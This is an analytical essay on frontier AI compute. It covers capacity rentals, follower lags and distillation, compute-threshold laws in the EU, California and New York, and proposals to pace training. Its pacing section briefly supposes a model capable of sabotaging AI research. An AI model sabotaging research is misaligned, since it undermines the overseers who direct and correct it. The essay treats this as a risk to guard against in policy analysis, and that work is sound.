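Meta's later record supports the argument better. It hired heavily in 2025, including through a $15 billion deal that brought in the chief executive of the data company Scale AI, and gave its new laboratory more chips. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark, which scored 155.1, about a point below OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from the month before. GPT-5.5 scored 158.2 two weeks later. In about a year, money and chips on a scale few companies could have afforded had brought Meta back to within a few points of the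 leaders, but not into the lead.

Capacity therefore seems necessary for competing at the frontier but a poor predictor of who will win. The same five companies could all train very large models, and much of the outcome then depends on differences in their methods, staff and management.

### Renting out Colossus

Computing capacity can also move quickly from one company to another. In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 alone equaled almost a quarter of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025. Building a site that size would have taken Anthropic much longer than renting one.

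Colossus 1 was worth less to its owner, SpaceX, than its capacity suggests. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, cites Bloomberg's finding that SpaceX had trouble with delays and mismatched chips when connecting the site to its other data centers. Tom's Hardware also blames the mixture of chip types in *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*. In a training run, the faster chips have to wait for the slower ones at every step. Serving users is easier to divide among different chips, and Anthropic planned to use the site mainly to raise Claude's usage limits for customers.

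Anthropic originally agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for compute until May 2029, and either side could end the deal with 90 days' notice, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO*. The companies have since expanded the deal. Cape Fear Advisors compares the two companies' filings in *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026) and finds that Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity. The contract could be worth up to $84.5 billion, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026).

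Google has also agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs from October 2026, and Reflection, the company behind Beam, has agreed to pay $150 million a month. SpaceX now earns more than half its money by renting computing to Anthropic and Google, according to Udinmwen (*SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, 2026). Musk has warned that renting out chips may be more profitable than using them to develop new AI.

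This is evidence against the idea that whoever builds the largest data centers will dominate. But it partly supports the loop, because most of the capacity went from a weaker developer to stronger ones that could pay more for it. If other owners also rent their chips to stronger developers, frontier training could become more concentrated even while ownership of the chips stays spread out.

Anthropic's position also depends on a competitor's decisions. Under the amended terms, either company can give 90 days' notice to end one agreement from January 2027 and the other from March. SpaceX could therefore take back all the capacity by the end of May if it wanted the chips for its own models or found a customer who would pay more.

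### What a gap in computing is worth in time

A follower with a tenth of the leader's computing capacity isn't necessarily far behind. If both have equally good methods and grow at the same rate, the formula for the interval between generations also gives the follower's lag, with the compute gap between the two developers replacing the increase in compute between generations. If capacity grows fourfold a year and methods add a threefold gain each year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute is 11 months behind and one with a hundredth is 22 months behind, and those lags stay constant as long as the compute ratios do.

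Comparing the United States and China gives a rough check on the formula. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much training compute as China, which should give it a 13-month lead (Heffernan, 2026, *United States vs China*). The formula also gives almost exactly 13 months. But the Institute puts the actual lead at around 6.5 months, and attributes the difference to Chinese developers training on the outputs of American models.

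At the same growth rates, a lag of 6.5 months corresponds to a compute gap of about fourfold. Learning from the leaders would then cut the compute a follower needs by a factor of about four, a large saving but not enough to offset a 16-fold disadvantage.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a different argument. It considers three ways for a developer with a tenth of the leaders' computing power to keep up: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods and distilling their models.

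Smaller companies have difficulty inventing better methods faster than the leaders, because testing ideas takes a lot of computing. The leaders can also pay staff more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. A shortage of chips may encourage smaller companies to take risks on more efficient designs, as DeepSeek did, but Epoch AI doubts that this outweighs the leaders' advantages.

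Copying a method is easier than discovering it, because knowing that it works saves a follower many failed experiments. Within months of OpenAI's o1, the first model trained to reason at length, several other developers had their own versions. One of these, DeepSeek-R1, took about 4e24 FLOP to train, perhaps a tenth as much as o1, though the o1 figure is speculative. A follower still has to work out the details and train a model, which may take several months, and the leaders can copy its useful ideas in the meantime.

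Distillation probably helps followers most. Developers can distill DeepSeek-R1's reasoning into another model with only about 4 billion tokens of its output. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, which Epoch AI considers enough to improve a model meaningfully.

However, distilled models lose some of the original model's ability, and smaller ones lose more. DeepSeek-R1 scores 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test, while its distilled versions score 62.1% with 32 billion parameters, 49.1% with 7 billion and 33.8% with 1.5 billion. Distilled models may also do better on well-known tests than on other work. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation narrows a compute gap by a factor of several, but less than ten.

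Leading developers can make distillation harder by hiding their models' reasoning, blocking suspicious accounts or restricting their best models to selected customers. Anthropic argues that stopping distillation and closing gaps in export controls could secure the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that policy, but the lower end of its range matches the Institute for Progress's estimate of the lead without distillation. Chinese officials and several Chinese developers reject the accusations of distillation.

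### How far open-weight models trail

From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The average difference was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

One of these models, Kimi K2.5, roughly matched Grok 4's score six months later with about 1/85 of Grok 4's estimated training compute. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026. It took about 5.8e24 FLOP to train and scored 148.2. Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size, so most followers can't expect to save that much compute.

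SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, found that open-weight models were catching up with closed ones faster. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues measured how long open-weight models took to match the first leading closed model of each era. For reasoning models, an open-weight model matched o1-preview 8.5 months after its release. For models that work as agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. By their count, the time has halved with each of three eras.

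This measure makes the followers look closer than they are, because the leaders keep releasing better models. Three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored 158.2 on Epoch AI's index to Kimi's 151.6. Three eras chosen in hindsight are also too few to establish a trend. Test scores can also overstate how useful an open-weight model is. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's combined score, but the firm's staff still preferred Fable for daily work.

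More recent evidence suggests the gap has stopped shrinking and may be widening. In October 2026, Epoch AI found the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity skills. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, from late November, cites a September estimate of a three-to-six-month lag and suggests it could grow to nine months. On Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47.

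The article attributes the change to tighter US rules on Chinese companies renting chips in other Asian countries, and to American developers' improved defenses against distillation. The nine-month figure is a forecast, and a change in the index's tests explains part of the difference in scores. But if the lag does grow, that would support the view that followers had stayed close because they could still get chips and learn from the leaders' models.

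### Why old runs spread while new ones don't

The number of companies that can do a "frontier-scale" run depends on the definition. A growing number can do a run as large as GPT-4's, but still very few can do one as large as the newest models'.

Reflection's $150-million-a-month deal with SpaceX rents about 46,000 H100-equivalents, if Reflection pays the same price per chip as Google and both get Blackwell chips. At 8-bit precision and 40% utilization, that is enough for a GPT-4-scale run every week, but a run of GPT-6 Astra's estimated size would take almost 17 months.

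At $2 per H100-hour, the chips for a GPT-4-scale run cost about $15 million, compared with about $1.1 billion for one of GPT-6 Astra's size. Many companies, universities and governments can afford the smaller run, but hardly any can afford the larger one and the experiments that precede it. The leaders' final runs take a small part of their research budgets, so a smaller company could attempt a run of similar size by putting nearly all its computing into it, but it would have few chips left for finding out how to train the model well.

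As chips and methods improve, more developers will be able to afford a run the size of today's largest, but by then the leaders will probably have moved on to larger ones. Access to any given level of ability therefore spreads, even if the same few companies stay ahead. A six-month lag may hardly matter to a business that wants a good programming assistant, but it matters much more to anyone trying to find software flaws before an attacker does.

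A constant lag could also grow if AI speeds up research mainly for the companies with the best models. Suppose a leader has ten times a follower's computing power and both add chips at the same rate. If the leader's methods improve ninefold a year and the follower's improve threefold, the tenfold gap in effective compute becomes thirtyfold after one year and ninetyfold after two. The follower could limit this by copying the new methods if it could learn about them, but a leader that kept its best models for internal research would reveal much less than one that sold access to them.

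So far, several leading developers have stayed close to one another and regularly traded first place. This evidence supports a small group at the frontier better than a single dominant company. Faster AI research is the most plausible way for that to change, because it could give one developer an advantage that the others couldn't rent or easily copy.

### Countries

Every model that has led the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI.

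The difference in computing is much larger. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, put its capacity at about 7% of Colossus 2's. The share is closer to 5.5% using the higher estimate for Colossus 2 that Epoch AI adopted at the end of November. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) gives the site a capacity of 81,000 H100-equivalents, about the same as the world's largest site had in August 2024. At 40% utilization, that is enough for about four GPT-4-scale runs a month at 16-bit precision, or eight at 8-bit.

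Chips limit China's AI computing more than electricity does. Nvidia's newest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient as Huawei's, so a Chinese site using Huawei chips would get only 40% of the computing from the same power supply, as Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* explains. Huawei also makes far fewer chips than Nvidia.

A single site is a poor measure of a country's computing capacity, however. The Institute for Progress estimates that China has access to 4.6 million H100-equivalents, including smuggled chips and about 1 million that Chinese companies rent abroad, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. The institute expects the total to reach 8.8 million in 2027. That is more than any one American developer had at the end of 2025, but many Chinese companies share it, and none could use it all for a training run.

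In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) propose a broader measure of national power in AI. They would record a nation's total computing speed and count its frontier models in the newest generation, the last three generations and all generations so far. Counting by generation comes from air power, where a few aircraft of the latest generation can defeat a larger number of old ones. They would separately measure how much of the computing and how many of the models are the nation's own, since a foreign supplier can cut off access.

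Computing speed is easier to measure than the number of frontier models. Clancy and Naugle measure speed in zettaFLOPS, or 1e21 operations per second, and Colossus 2 alone has a peak speed of about 2.9 zettaFLOPS at 8-bit precision. The number of models depends on what qualifies as frontier. Since 2023, China has had none if only models that took first place on Epoch AI's index count, but several if models within seven months of the leader count.

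A government could also raise its count by paying for many similar models. Colossus 2 has enough computing capacity for dozens of GPT-4-scale runs a month, but even a hundred such models would add little to American power. Clancy and Naugle describe their measures as notional and plan to refine them. It would help to add how many months a nation's best model trails the world's best, because training more models of the same quality wouldn't improve that figure.

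## Rules triggered by the size of a training run

A company must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body, if it uses more than 1e25 FLOP to train a model it plans to offer in the European Union. California has a similar rule for models above 1e26 FLOP, and New York will have one from January 1, 2027. These limits are usually called compute thresholds. Developers can still train models above them, but they take on extra duties, such as assessing the model's risks and reporting serious incidents.

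Lawmakers based these duties on training compute rather than on what a model can do, because compute is known earlier. Developers set aside the chips for a large run in advance, but nobody can test a model until it has been trained. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add that training compute combines the size of the model and the amount of data in a single number. The Commission accepts that this number is an imperfect guide to a model's abilities.

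Large runs were also rare when the EU chose its threshold. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that only "a handful of companies" were developing models in the most heavily regulated class. GPT-4's training run used an estimated 2.1e25 FLOP, about twice the threshold.

### The EU AI Act

Under the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task) is presumed to have "systemic risk" if its training took more than 1e25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which reproduces the law as it stood on July 27, 2026, still gives that figure. The duties for such models have applied since August 2025. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission can enforce them with fines from August 2, 2026, though developers have until August 2027 to bring older models into line.

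A developer should estimate the total training compute before it starts the large pretraining run. If the estimate is above 1e25 FLOP, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission of the amount and how it was calculated. If the estimate is lower, the developer has to keep a running total, because later training could take the model over the threshold. Developers can estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, utilization and running time, as in the count of runs per month. The estimate has to be accurate to within 30%, and an 8-bit operation counts the same as a 16-bit one.

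Post-training counts toward the total, and so does the computing used to generate private synthetic data, including samples the developer throws away. A developer that generates 100 answers and trains on the best 10 has to count the computing used for all 100. It can leave out exploratory research, failed experiments with synthetic data, and safety tests.

Post-training can add a lot to a model's training compute, as it did for Beam. Beam's pretraining took about 3.3e24 FLOP, a third of the threshold, and its reinforcement learning used about 1.7 times as much chip time. If the chips did as much arithmetic per hour in both stages, the total was about 9e24 FLOP, just under the threshold. The actual total is probably lower, since chips usually do less arithmetic per hour in reinforcement learning, but generating any private synthetic data would add to it.

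The Commission treats everything a developer builds on one large pretraining run as the same model. If GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-5.1 all came from a single run, as Nesov thinks, they are one model under its guidelines, but the developer has to keep assessing that model's risks as it changes.

A company that modifies another developer's model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. For a model of GPT-6 Astra's estimated size, the threshold would be about 5e26 FLOP, as much as all of Grok 4's training. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is instead a third of 1e25 FLOP, about 160 times less. Much smaller modifications, such as distilling DeepSeek-R1's reasoning into another model, can change a model's capabilities.

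Unreleased models are largely outside the EU rules. The act excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before it puts them on the market. But the Commission considers a model on the market if the company uses it internally for something essential to a product or service it provides to others. It is unclear whether that covers a model that helps design the company's next product.

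### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 1e26 operations. The total includes operations used in the original run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other major changes by the developer. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

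Anyone who has trained such a model, or started training one intending to use that much compute, is a "frontier developer". When releasing a model, frontier developers have to publish basic facts about it, such as its intended uses. They also have to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger.

Most of SB 53's heavier duties apply only to frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. These developers have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They also have to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessments of the risks from using their models internally. The law therefore covers unreleased models much more clearly than the EU rules do.

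New York's RAISE Act, which isn't in force yet, has almost the same definitions as California's law. The state amended it in March 2026 to bring the two closer. The final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and requires large developers to register with the state and help pay for its oversight. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the registration portal is already open and that the attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit in November 2026.

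| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 1e25 FLOP | 1e26 operations | 1e26 operations |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | In force | Starts January 1, 2027 |
| Post-training | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Private synthetic data | Counts | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Exploratory experiments | Don't count | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Unreleased models | Mostly not covered | Covered | Covered |
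| Notice of each large run | Required | Not required | Not required |

Neither state law mentions experiments, but a large enough experiment could itself produce a frontier model. An experiment a tenth the size of GPT-6 Astra's training run would take about 1.6e26 FLOP, which is over the threshold.

Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law. The Paypers reports that it takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds independent audits.

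### What one site can do

In summer 2026, Colossus 2 had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. At 40% utilization and 16-bit precision, its monthly capacity was:

1.1 million × 9.9e14 FLOP per second × 0.4 × 2.63 million seconds ≈ 1.14e27 FLOP

This is enough for about 114 runs at the EU threshold or 11 at the California and New York threshold. With the site's current 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, the figures are 153 and 15. Both figures double at 8-bit precision.

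A developer can reach either threshold with a cluster far smaller than Colossus 2. At 8-bit precision and 40% utilization, about 1,600 H100s can do 1e25 FLOP in three months, and 16,000 can do 1e26. At $2 per chip-hour, the two runs would cost about $7 million and $70 million. Reflection's deal with SpaceX gives it enough capacity to do 1e26 FLOP in about a month.

Regulators are unlikely to receive 153 notifications a month from one site, because developers have little reason to release that many separately pretrained models. Cheaper computing matters more because it lets more companies reach a threshold that once applied to very few.

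### How many models are above the thresholds

By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models that probably took at least 1e25 FLOP to train, and couldn't rule out another 22. The 33 came from a dozen developers, including the Saudi oil company Aramco, so the phrase "handful of companies" was already out of date.

Many of these figures are rough. When a developer hadn't published enough detail, Epoch AI often estimated the compute from the model's test scores. It checked this method on models with known training compute and found that the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Several models on the list are only slightly above 1e25 FLOP, so with an error of that size, their true compute could be below the threshold.

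It can be just as hard to tell whether a model is above California's threshold of 1e26 FLOP. Epoch AI puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4e25 FLOP in this list, but at 4e26, four times the threshold, in its list of the largest known runs.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) also projects how many models will be trained with more than 1e26 FLOP. Epoch AI first projected the size of the largest run from spending, chip performance and training time, then assumed that other models would be spread out below it roughly as in the past. It counted only notable models, such as those that set records or have many users, and only one model per new training run.

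| Start of year | Central projection | Range across scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10 | – |
| 2027 | About 30 | 10 to 80 |
| 2028 | 80 | – |
| 2030 | 235 | 61 to 528 |

Estimates put seven known models above 1e26 FLOP, well short of the central projection of about 30 by the start of 2027. Four are from before 2026 (Grok 3, GPT-4.5, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4) and three are from 2026 (Claude Mythos, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra). The true number is almost certainly higher, because Google and other developers don't publish the size of their runs.

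The largest runs have also grown more slowly than Epoch AI assumed. Its central projection was growth of 4.6-fold a year, or about 11-fold between Grok 3 in February 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The estimates for those two models imply growth of only 3.5-fold to 5.3-fold over that period. The actual count may therefore turn out nearer the low end of the range, but outsiders can't confirm this without more information from developers.

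A large number of models is a bigger problem for the EU than for California. EU developers must notify the Commission of each model and keep assessing it, while a California developer can cover all its models with one published plan. If ten companies trained 200 models, California would have ten plans to check, plus reports on new releases.

### What a per-run threshold misses

The EU threshold applies to each model separately, so a developer could train 100 models with 9e24 FLOP each, or 9e26 FLOP in total, without any of them reaching it. Merging the models afterwards wouldn't avoid the rules, because the Commission would add up their training compute. But if the models stay separate, the developer has no extra duties unless the Commission decides that one of them is as capable as the most advanced models.

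Most research compute also goes uncounted. Epoch AI estimates that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to something other than the final training runs of released models. There are good reasons not to add all of that to a model's total. One experiment can inform several models or none, and if safety tests counted, a developer that ran more of them would reach the threshold sooner. But this research also produces the methods that make the next model more capable, so the total omits much of what drives progress.

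Distillation can make a model more capable than its official training compute suggests. Suppose a developer trains a model with 1.6e27 FLOP, keeps it private and uses its answers to train a smaller model with 9e24 FLOP. The developer has to count the compute used to generate the answers toward the smaller model's total, but not the compute used to train the larger model. Generating 100 billion tokens with a model that has 100 billion active parameters would take only about 2e22 FLOP, so the smaller model could stay below the EU threshold. In California, the larger model would bring the developer under SB 53 even if it were never released.

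Better methods have a similar effect without a larger model. Grok 4 is well above both thresholds. Kimi K2.5 roughly matched its score but appears to be below both, at an estimated 5.8e24 FLOP. That estimate may leave out some of the computing that the EU counts, but the total would have to be about 70% higher to reach 1e25 FLOP.

California's lawmakers acknowledged in the introduction to SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, could pose catastrophic risks in future and might need another law. The European Commission can already classify such a model as having systemic risk, even if its training compute is below the EU's threshold.

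### Using the threshold as a first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds can fairly answer that regulators only need a threshold to decide where to look first. The EU law mostly works this way. A developer that trains a model with more than 1e25 FLOP can argue, using test results as evidence, that the model isn't among the most advanced. It has to prove its case, and its duties continue while the Commission decides.

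Exemptions should become easier to get for developers of GPT-4-scale models as the best models improve, because the Commission compares a model with the most advanced ones available at the time. The Commission can't exempt a model just because its developer has added safeguards, though the developer can use those safeguards to meet its duties.

A compute threshold gives early warning of large training runs, but it works less well for small models that are dangerous. The Commission has to notice and assess such a model before classifying it, and may not do so until after release. By then, if the developer has published the model's parameters, people will already have copies.

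### Changing the threshold

Governments could also raise the thresholds as runs grow. When the AI Act entered into force in August 2024, its threshold of 1e25 FLOP was a fifth of the size of the largest known run. A threshold set at a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's estimated size would be about 3.2e26 FLOP, or about 32 times as high.

But if the aim is to cover models above a fixed level of ability, the threshold should fall. If better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year, a developer could now match a 1e25 FLOP model from August 2024 with about 8e23 FLOP. At $2 per H100-hour, that run would cost little more than half a million dollars. A threshold this low would cover many small companies and university groups, while one that follows the frontier would exempt models more capable than GPT-4.

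The EU act refers to the most advanced models of the day, which favors raising the threshold. Raising it makes sense for dangers that only the newest models create, but not for a danger that stays just as serious when many developers can build the same kind of model, so no single number can suit both kinds of danger.

The Commission can change the EU threshold without a new act of parliament, but only the Legislature can change California's. An earlier draft of the California law let the attorney general adjust which developers it covered, but lawmakers removed that power, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend changes every year. Its first report is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

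The department has to consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can check. This part of the law, reproduced by Counsel Stack, also favors simple definitions. A compute threshold is simple, and developers can generally tell in advance whether they will cross it, but the conflicting estimates for GPT-4.5 show that outsiders have trouble checking. California could make checking easier by requiring developers to report the size of each large run to the state, as they already do in the EU.

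A threshold in dollars would partly adjust for falling computing prices. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that took more than 1e26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, according to another California State Assembly analysis. At $2 per H100-hour, $100 million now buys about 1.4e26 FLOP at 8-bit precision, so the cost condition would already exempt some models above 1e26. It would exempt larger models as computing got cheaper.

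### Rules based on the developer

Rules that apply to a whole company can cover work that rules based on single runs would miss. New York first planned to base its heavier duties on a developer's total computing costs for training frontier models. Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* gives the threshold as $100 million, so the costs of several runs would have counted together. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the state later replaced this test with California's $500 million revenue test.

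A revenue threshold is easy to check, and it spares small companies that can't afford a large compliance staff from the heavier duties. But revenue is a poor measure of how much AI research a company does. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and nothing to sell could train the world's largest model and still not count as a large developer. If it kept the model private, it wouldn't have to publish a safety plan or send summaries of internal risks to the state.

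Annual spending on research compute would be a better trigger than the size of a training run. A threshold of $1 billion a year would have covered OpenAI in 2024 but not MiniMax or Z.ai, which spent far less. The total would include experiments and unreleased models. Because it would also be the same however a developer divided its compute among runs, the rule would be harder to avoid by splitting up a project.

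Spending also has weaknesses as a trigger, because it depends on the price of chips, and a company that owns its hardware may account for it differently from one that rents. A fixed spending threshold would also miss a small developer that built a dangerous model cheaply. Governments could therefore use spending to trigger company-wide duties, such as those covering security and the internal use of models, and keep a per-run threshold to decide which models need testing before release. Chip-hours, adjusted for chip speed, would be a steadier measure than dollars, since a company's spending can jump when it rents short-term capacity at high prices, as Anthropic's did.

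## Limits on the pace of training and how they could be checked

A developer that meets its duties under a compute threshold can still train a model of any size as soon as it likes. Pacing would limit how soon developers build or use more capable models. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) distinguishes pacing, which means choosing a speed, from a pause, but complains that nobody knows how pacing would work in practice.

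The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) tries to answer that. The project is a nonprofit research group that wants to delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). It spent less than a week on its proposals and calls them tentative.

### Caps on the size of a run

A government could ban training runs above a certain number of FLOP. This would block larger pretraining runs, the usual way to produce a new generation of models.

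A cap on the size of training runs would become less effective every year, because better methods get more out of the same compute. If a government capped runs at 2.1e25 FLOP, GPT-4's estimated size, and methods became three times as efficient each year, a developer could match the results of today's 1.6e27 FLOP run in just under four years while staying under the cap. If methods became ten times as efficient each year, it would take less than two years. Progress might be slower, since some methods work best in large runs. But the cap would also free many chips for experiments, which could speed progress up. Colossus 2 could do about 146 runs of the permitted size a month at 8-bit precision. Developers could also keep improving their existing models unless the cap covered post-training.

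OpenAI has suggested measuring models by perplexity, another way of expressing pretraining loss. It published its models' perplexity in November 2026, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, hoped that developers could agree on common limits. Better methods lower the loss just as more compute does, so a limit on perplexity wouldn't weaken as methods improved. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that perplexity ignores post-training and that scores depend on the test text and on how each model divides text into tokens. By this measure, GPT-5.2 was hardly better than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier.

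Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an international agreement, led by the United States and China, that would limit the scale of training and stop dangerous research until AI development can proceed without catastrophic risks. People could keep using today's safe applications.

The two restrictions complement each other, because a cap on size alone leaves developers free to find better methods and a ban on research alone leaves them free to use known methods in larger runs. The ban is much harder to enforce than the cap, because ten H100s can do a 1e22 FLOP experiment in about two weeks and some ideas need no chips until someone tests them.

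### A minimum share of computing for customers

The AI Futures Project would instead limit how developers use their computing power. Each frontier company would have to use at least 70% of it to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that it publishes. The remaining 5% could go to private work on more capable models, including training. As a stopgap, the government could start by requiring 100% for customers, which would stop all frontier training.

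These shares would change Anthropic's operations a great deal. In the first half of 2026, at least 66% of its computing went to training, research and internal use. If all of that went to making models more capable, a fall to 5% would be a 13-fold cut. With capacity growing fourfold a year and methods improving threefold, a developer would need about a year to make up the difference. The AI Futures Project assumes that published safety research would improve capabilities as much as another 5% of the computing. On that assumption, the cut is closer to sevenfold, or about nine months of normal growth. Both times would be longer if methods improved more slowly.

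The 25% share is for published research because regulators would struggle to tell safety research from other research. A company that did ordinary capabilities research on these chips would pay for all of it and share the results with its competitors. But researchers might avoid using the company's best methods in safety experiments, since they would have to publish those too. The AI Futures Project would start at about 5%, adjust the publication rules, and raise the share to 25% once the research seemed useful for safety without helping capabilities much.

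Companies could get around the 70% rule in several ways. A company could sell computing power to a customer, then buy the training data the customer made with it. It could also train on records of what its models did for users. The AI Futures Project would ban both. It has no full answer to companies that generate a large stock of data before the rule starts, or to researchers who find more efficient ways to run existing models.

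A bigger weakness of a fixed-share limit is that developers' fleets grow. If a fleet quadruples in a year, 5% of it is as much computing as 20% of the original fleet. A fixed share therefore sets a developer back once and then lets it continue at close to its old rate, apart from the effect of slower research. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) suggests a fixed amount instead, such as 10% of what a company spent on computing at the end of 2026, or zero.

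The AI Futures Project also modeled the 70% and 25% minimums, starting when AI has fully automated software engineering. It found that a constant share adds most of the extra time while models are still relatively weak. The project would rather have that time later, when mistakes would be more dangerous and AI could do more of the safety research.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, November 2026) proposes a simpler limit, capping research on more capable models at 15% of a company's computing. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. In their example, a company that spends 64% of its computing on such research would have to cut that share about fourfold. The cut alone equals seven months of normal growth, and slower research could plausibly account for the rest of the delay. They think a year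 is probably too short to prevent disaster and would use it to prepare stronger rules.

### A delay before a new model helps build the next

Governments could let companies train new models but make them wait before using them in AI research. The AI Futures Project proposed in August that only models at least nine months old should help with AI research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a shorter wait as part of an outline for US legislation. The wait would start at 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend it. Anthropic is already trying a 14-day wait.

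A wait targets the feedback loop between better models and faster research. METR found that the length of task a model can complete, called its time horizon, doubles about every 3.6 months, so the age of the newest model researchers are allowed to use makes a large difference. The table assumes the best model available has a time horizon of 27 hours. The delays are medians from *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), which uses the AI Futures Project's forecasting model.

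| Wait | Time horizon of the best model allowed in research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 25 hours | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | 15 to 18 hours | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 9 months | 5 hours | – | – |

The later milestone slips by more than the length of the wait because when one model starts helping later, the next arrives later too. A wait also has more effect when progress is faster, because a model of the same age is then further behind. Compared with fixed shares of computing, the nine-month rule would allow faster progress at first and slower progress once models were very capable. The AI Futures Project thinks skeptics of rapid self-improvement could accept the rule for that reason, since they would expect it to slow progress only a little.

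Another benefit is that the public could get a model before the company's researchers did. Governments and businesses would have time to find its dangers before it helped build a stronger one. The wait would also delay the first chance for a model capable of sabotaging AI research to do so.

The modeled delays for Amodei's proposal are probably too long. Lifland assumed that the wait would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement, but Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". A developer that improved its model in small steps might seldom trigger the wait. Amodei would also exempt safety work, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Someone has to decide which work qualifies, and Anthropic makes that decision in its own 14-day trial.

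Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Even over six generations of models, which Häggström regards as optimistic, the waits would total only 12 weeks. Lifland is more positive, calling the effect "non-negligible" and the trial good practice for longer waits.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

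Anthropic also postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its security by then. Amodei said that no incident prompted the decision.

Lifland estimates that the late start postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, and thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The delay is short mainly because Anthropic's staff can still run experiments, write practice tasks and use the models they already have, and the chips meant for pretraining can do other work until January.

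A delayed run can also make up lost time. Suppose a four-month run is delayed by six weeks. In that time, a fleet that grows fourfold a year gains 17% more chips, and methods that improve threefold a year become about 13% more efficient. If Anthropic uses both gains and the extra chips speed up the run in proportion, pretraining takes about 13 weeks instead of 17, recovering more than four of the six lost weeks.

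A 14-day wait can have a larger effect than a single six-week delay because it applies to every new model and slows the research as well as one training run. Stopping all research for six weeks would have a much larger effect than either.

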